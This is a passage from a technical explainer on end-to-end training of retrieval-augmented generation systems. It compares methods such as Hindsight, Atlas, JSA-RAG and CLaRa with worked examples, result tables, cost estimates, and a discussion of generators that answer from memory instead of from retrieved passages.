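$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\bigr] - \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\eta)$$

where *Q* is the guide's distribution over passages. The first term trains the generator on passages that the guide selects. The second moves the ordinary retriever towards the guide's choices. In theory, the expression can never exceed the log likelihood from the sum over all passages, and it equals it when the guide's distribution matches the posterior shares.

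A generator trained only on the guide's passages would be unprepared for those from the ordinary retriever, which doesn't have access to the answer. The researchers therefore mixed passages from both retrievers and increased the ordinary retriever's share towards the end of training.

Hindsight was tested on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker bases replies on Wikipedia. With the original summed loss, the passage used for the recorded reply was among the top ten retrieved 52.8% of the time. Hindsight raised this to 63.9%. Retrieving 100 passages with the original method reached only 55.8%, so a longer list would not have solved the problem. The generator's replies also shared more distinctive words with the top passage, and the overlap score rose from 17.5 to 20.8.

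On MS MARCO questions, which usually have one right answer, the top-ten figure rose only from 53.2% to 54.4%. The guide therefore seems worth its extra complexity mainly for conversation and other open-ended writing.

### Four losses and little difference between them

*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis et al., 2022) compared four ways of training the retriever alongside the generator. The generator, a T5 model, encodes each passage separately and then attends to all of them while writing. After training on 64 examples, an 11-billion-parameter version answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly, almost three points more than PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and no retrieval.

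The researchers pre-trained a smaller version with each loss on text with missing words, then fine-tuned it on questions, conversations and fact-checking claims. The last two columns give the average score over those three tasks:

| Retriever loss in pre-training | What raises a passage's score | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed retriever) | – | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Attention distillation | The generator attends to it more while writing | 43.0 | 51.4 |
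| EMDR² | It adds more to the summed likelihood than its current share would suggest | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| Perplexity distillation | It makes the output more likely when read alone | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Leave-one-out | Removing it makes the output less likely | 43.7 | 50.8 |

Perplexity distillation is the KL method, and EMDR² uses the summed likelihood to train only the retriever. Izacard and colleagues found no systematic difference among the four losses. They chose perplexity distillation because it was more stable than attention distillation and EMDR² and required less computation than leave-one-out.

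Pre-training the generator with retrieved passages had the larger effect. With 64 examples, the average score was 30.0 without joint pre-training and 42.2 when the generator was pre-trained with a fixed retriever. With 1,024 examples, the averages were 34.9 and 51.1. Updating the retriever during pre-training added at most 3.5 points with 64 examples and almost nothing with 1,024. The researchers conclude that pre-training mostly teaches the generator to use and combine retrieved text.

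Updating the retriever during fine-tuning mattered more. With 1,024 examples, the average was 48.3 with a fixed retriever and 51.7 when the researchers trained everything. On Natural Questions, the score rose from 38.0% to 47.0%. Their retriever, Contriever, had never trained on labelled questions, so it probably gained more from fine-tuning than a current commercial retriever would.

Attention distillation depends on an assumption that the likelihood methods avoid, namely that a passage gets a lot of attention because it is useful. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling the Magic*, tested when this works, using Contriever and Falcon-1b, a generator with about one billion parameters. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of the top five passages contained the answer, and the share answered correctly:

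| Training | Natural Questions: answer in top five / correct | TriviaQA: answer in top five / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Generator fine-tuned, retriever unchanged | 39.1% / 31.8% | 51.6% / 44.6% |
| The same, then retriever trained | 64.5% / 35.2% | 64.3% / 54.6% |
| Retriever trained with an untuned generator from the start | 3.0% / 27.2% | 2.2% / 30.6% |

Training with an untuned generator made the retriever nearly useless. In the successful runs, the generator attended more to tokens similar to the answer and to nouns in the question, and Li and colleagues propose measuring this before training the retriever. The measure didn't work for perplexity distillation, and they tested it only on small models. The more useful lesson is to train the generator to use the passages first, and then use it to train the retriever.

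### Sampling passages with a corrected guide

A guide can be wrong too, especially early in training. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, keep the guide but check its suggestions against the retriever and the generator. Their method, JSA-RAG, computes a weight for each passage that the guide proposes:

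$$w(d) = \frac{p_\eta(d \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, d)}{q(d \mid x, y)}$$

Here *q* is the guide's probability for the passage. The program keeps a current passage and accepts a proposed replacement with probability min(1, *w*_new/*w*_current). Suppose the guide gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Their weights are about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.08. The program accepts a proposed move from B to C about 31% of the time and always accepts one from C to B.

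Over many steps, this selects the three passages in proportion to their posterior probabilities of 0.24, 0.69 and 0.07, even though the guide's probabilities were different. The method takes 50 steps per example, treats the selected passages as labels, and trains the retriever, the guide and the generator on them.

They compared JSA-RAG with the summed loss and with VRAG, a method similar to Hindsight. The generator was Mistral-7B. Retrieval here is how often the top passage was the one that GPT-4o had picked as best from 100 candidates:

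| Method | TriviaQA retrieval | TriviaQA answers | Natural Questions retrieval | Natural Questions answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed loss | 36.0% | 72.8% | 27.6% | 50.5% |
| VRAG | 36.8% | 72.3% | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| JSA-RAG | 37.4% | 75.2% | 29.2% | 51.1% |

On TriviaQA, VRAG produced a better retriever than the summed loss, but its answers scored half a point lower. Cao and colleagues present this as a mismatch between the retriever and the generator, which a shared objective is supposed to prevent. They report a similar case on MS MARCO, where only one of the two answer scores fell, by 0.09 points. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

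A later experiment suggests that the VRAG generator hadn't learned to use its retriever. The researchers froze the retrievers and trained each generator further with the top ten passages together in the prompt. VRAG then scored 75.5% on TriviaQA, compared with 74.8% for the summed loss. JSA-RAG still led with 76.1%, but its advantage over the summed loss had shrunk from 2.4 points to 1.3, so ordinary generator training recovered about half of the more complicated method's gain.

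On OR-QuAC, a set of conversational questions with 68,000 passages, updating the passage encoder mattered more than the choice of method. The passage encoder and its index stayed fixed in the main experiments. Training the encoder too, and rebuilding the index every 100 steps, raised the share of questions with the right passage ranked first from 39.0% to 47.8% for the summed loss and from 40.4% to 49.4% for JSA-RAG. For a small collection, this is probably worth trying before changing the loss.

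### Giving both parts the same vectors

In all these systems, the retriever compares vectors while the generator reads text. Training on the answer loss can raise or lower the retriever's score for a passage, but no gradient passes through the words themselves. *CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives both parts the same representation. A compressor turns each document into a short series of vectors, which the retriever uses for matching and the generator reads in place of the text.

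The researchers first trained the compressor on two million Wikipedia passages, using questions and paraphrases that another language model wrote from them. They then froze the compressor and trained a query encoder and the generator on the answer loss.

To see how the loss reaches the retriever, suppose the generator reads a blend of the document vectors, *r* = Σπ_j*z*_j, where π_j is a document's softmax share at temperature τ. If *g* is the direction in which changing *r* would most increase the log likelihood of the answer, then

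$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, r)}{\partial s_d} = \frac{\pi_d}{\tau}\; g^{T}(z_d - r)$$

A document's score rises if moving the blend towards its vector would make the right answer more likely. Suppose τ is 1 and museum passages A, B and C measure 0, 2 and −1 along *g*. With the original shares, the blend measures 0.07, and the gradients are −0.03, +0.36 and −0.33. Unlike the summed loss, this method doesn't need a separate generator run for each passage.

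In practice, the system selects the top few documents instead of blending all of them. Straight-through estimation uses this selection to generate the answer but computes the gradient as if the documents had been blended using soft weights. The resulting training signal for the retriever is only approximate, because the generator did not use the blend to produce its answer.

The results are good for a system that compresses its documents by a factor of 16, but they don't show that it answers better than systems that read full text. With Mistral-7B, its average F1 over four question sets was 40.3, compared with 42.0 for DRO, another jointly trained method. He and colleagues write that the compressed system beats DRO on Natural Questions, 51.4 to 51.0, but their results table lists the compressed system's score as 50.9.

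CLaRa also does less retrieval than its description suggests. An ordinary retriever first finds 20 candidates, and the trained part reorders them. Its best recall figure, 96.2% in the top five on HotpotQA, comes from candidate lists to which the researchers added the correct documents. They say the method needs no relevance labels, and the loss uses none, but they also added annotated positive documents to the candidate lists for training. A developer without such labels may therefore get weaker results.

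Here too, better retrieval did not always lead to better answers. Starting from the compressor's first training stage gave better retrieval than starting from a version also trained to answer questions, but average F1 at four-fold compression was lower (34.3 against 39.7). When the candidates were guaranteed to include the right documents, the first-stage version scored higher (67.6 against 63.1), so its better retrieval evidently helped only when those documents were available.

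### Systems that search several times

In most agentic systems, developers train only the generator, or agent, and leave the retriever unchanged. *CoSearch* (2026) compares such a fixed retriever with an oracle, an idealised retriever that no real system has. The oracle raised F1 by up to 26.8% in relative terms, which would take a score of 40 to about 51. That gain is an upper limit on what better retrieval could add, so joint training should recover only part of it. CoSearch trains both parts and reports better answers than Search-R1, which trains only the agent.

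Repeated searches make it harder to tell which retrieval contributed to an answer. Suppose the agent's first query returns passages A and C, and a second query about the architect returns passage B. If the agent then gives the right date and both searches get the same reward, the retriever learns that A and C were good results. If the agent misreads B, the retriever is penalized for its best result. Comparing several attempts that differ in one search would give a clearer signal, but each attempt requires a full run of the agent.

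*Agentic-R* (2026) trains the agent and the retriever in turn. Alternating is simpler than updating both at once, because each is trained while the other stays fixed. But the retriever is trained on queries from the earlier agent, and the next version of the agent may write different ones. Developers should therefore collect new queries before each round, and stop training when a round no longer improves answers on held-out questions.

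### How much of the error belongs to each part

*A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models* (Basu et al., 2024) derives a bound on excess risk, the difference between a system's expected loss and the lowest loss it could have had. The bound separates the retriever's contribution from that of the predictor, which is the generator in this case.

A simplified version works for a single question. In the museum example, the loss is −log 0.215, or 1.54. A perfect retriever would always retrieve B, lowering the loss to −log 0.80, or 0.22. If the best possible generator gave the date a probability of 0.98 when given B, the loss would be 0.02. The retriever accounts for 1.31 of the excess loss and the generator for 0.20 (the two add up to 1.52 before rounding).

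How the reduction in loss is split between the retriever and the generator depends on which improves first. With the original retriever, the better generator would lower the loss by only 0.15, from 1.54 to 1.39, because it would rarely receive passage B. With the improved retriever, it lowers the loss by 0.20. The order affects the split much more when both parts are weak, and training only one of them can then look useless.

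A more flexible retriever or generator can come closer to the best possible loss, but it needs more examples to do so reliably. The results in Atlas fit this explanation. With 64 examples, training only the question encoder scored higher than training the whole retriever (45.7 against 44.1), but with 1,024 examples it scored slightly lower (51.0 against 51.7).

### What joint training costs

The largest extra cost is usually rebuilding the index. Izacard and colleagues estimate it, as a share of the other training computation, with

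$$\text{overhead} = \frac{N \cdot P_{\text{ret}}}{4 \cdot B \cdot K \cdot P_{\text{gen}} \cdot R}$$

where *N* is the number of passages, *B* the number of questions per step, *K* the number of passages per question and *R* the number of steps between rebuilds. *P*_ret and *P*_gen are the parameter counts of the retriever and the generator. With 37 million passages, 64 questions per step, 20 passages per question, a rebuild every 1,000 steps and a generator 25 times the size of the retriever, the overhead is about 30%.

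Cao and colleagues trained on one question per step, so they did far less training between rebuilds. One rebuild for 24 million Wikipedia passages took six hours on their hardware, and rebuilding every 100 steps would have added 50 days to one experiment. They tried intervals of 2,000 to 5,000 steps and saw only marginal gains. JSA-RAG training itself is fairly quick by comparison, taking 198 seconds per 100 steps on OR-QuAC, against 148 for the summed loss.

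In Atlas, two ways of handling an outdated index took less computation than rebuilding it and kept most of the benefit of training the retriever. The first was to retrieve a longer list from the old index and reorder it with the current retriever, which added about 10% to the computation and performed as well as rebuilding. The second was to train only the question encoder. With 1,024 examples, this raised the average score from 48.3 with a fixed retriever to 51.0, compared with 51.7 for full training.

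These gains are useful, but there is still little evidence that joint training works better than good separate training. The fixed retrievers in these comparisons got no feedback from the generator, and methods that train only the retriever on such feedback also produced gains of several points. In the early experiment by Karpukhin and colleagues, separate training did slightly better than joint training.

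Joint training also ties the retriever to one generator, so a developer who switches generators may have to repeat the training. A drop in accuracy is also harder to diagnose, because both parts have changed. Joint training makes the most sense for a team that owns both sets of weights, has plenty of questions with answers but few relevance labels, and expects to keep the same generator for some time.

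Such a team could start with a good existing retriever and fine-tune the generator on its results. It could then train the question encoder on the generator's feedback, and update the passage encoder only if answers are still improving. After each step, the team could compare the system with a copy saved beforehand to see whether the step was worth the effort.

### Right answers that do not rest on the passages

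Like the generator's own loss, the shared objective does not depend on where the right answer comes from. A generator that has memorized the museum's date gives it a probability of 0.94 with passage A, 0.97 with B and 0.90 with C. The total likelihood is 0.93, so the loss is close to zero and the gradient for B is only +0.007. Passage A has a posterior share of 0.51, so training treats it as the most probable source of the date, even though it doesn't contain the date.

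In the failed runs by Li and colleagues, the retriever found a passage with the answer for only 3.0% of Natural Questions, but the system answered 27.2% correctly. For at least 24% of the questions, the system gave the right answer even though none of the five passages contained it, so the answer presumably came from the generator's parameters. Someone who tracked only accuracy would have thought the system was mediocre and missed that the retriever was broken.

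CLaRa also gives the generator a way to get information without the documents. Its generator reads the query vectors as well as the document vectors, and the answer loss trains both the query encoder and the generator. When He and colleagues translated one set of query vectors into words, they found "NFL" and "Oklahoma", which were not in the question but did appear in the right document. They interpret this as reasoning that helps retrieval. The words could equally come from facts about the player in the question that the encoder learned in training. In that case, the encoder may also be passing such facts straight to the generator, and removing a document wouldn't stop it.

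Jointly trained systems can nonetheless depend heavily on their document collections. Lewis and colleagues asked their system about 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a Wikipedia index from the matching year, it named about 70% of the leaders correctly. Accuracy fell to 12% when it used the 2018 index for 2016 leaders, and to 4% when it used the 2016 index for 2018 leaders. The index determined most of these answers. But the generator had only 400 million parameters and stored such facts poorly, and a current model could easily have memorized many of the names.

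Hindsight's guide and faithfulness rewards both encourage the generator to use its passages, whether or not those passages are true. A false passage gets as much credit as a true one if it leads to the recorded answer, and when the recorded answer is wrong, a true passage that contradicts it gets a penalty.

After joint training, a developer can repeat the index test on a few hundred facts from the real collection. One copy of the index contains the current documents, and the other contains an older or edited version. If the answers don't change with the index, the system has learned to answer the questions without its documents, even if its accuracy went up.
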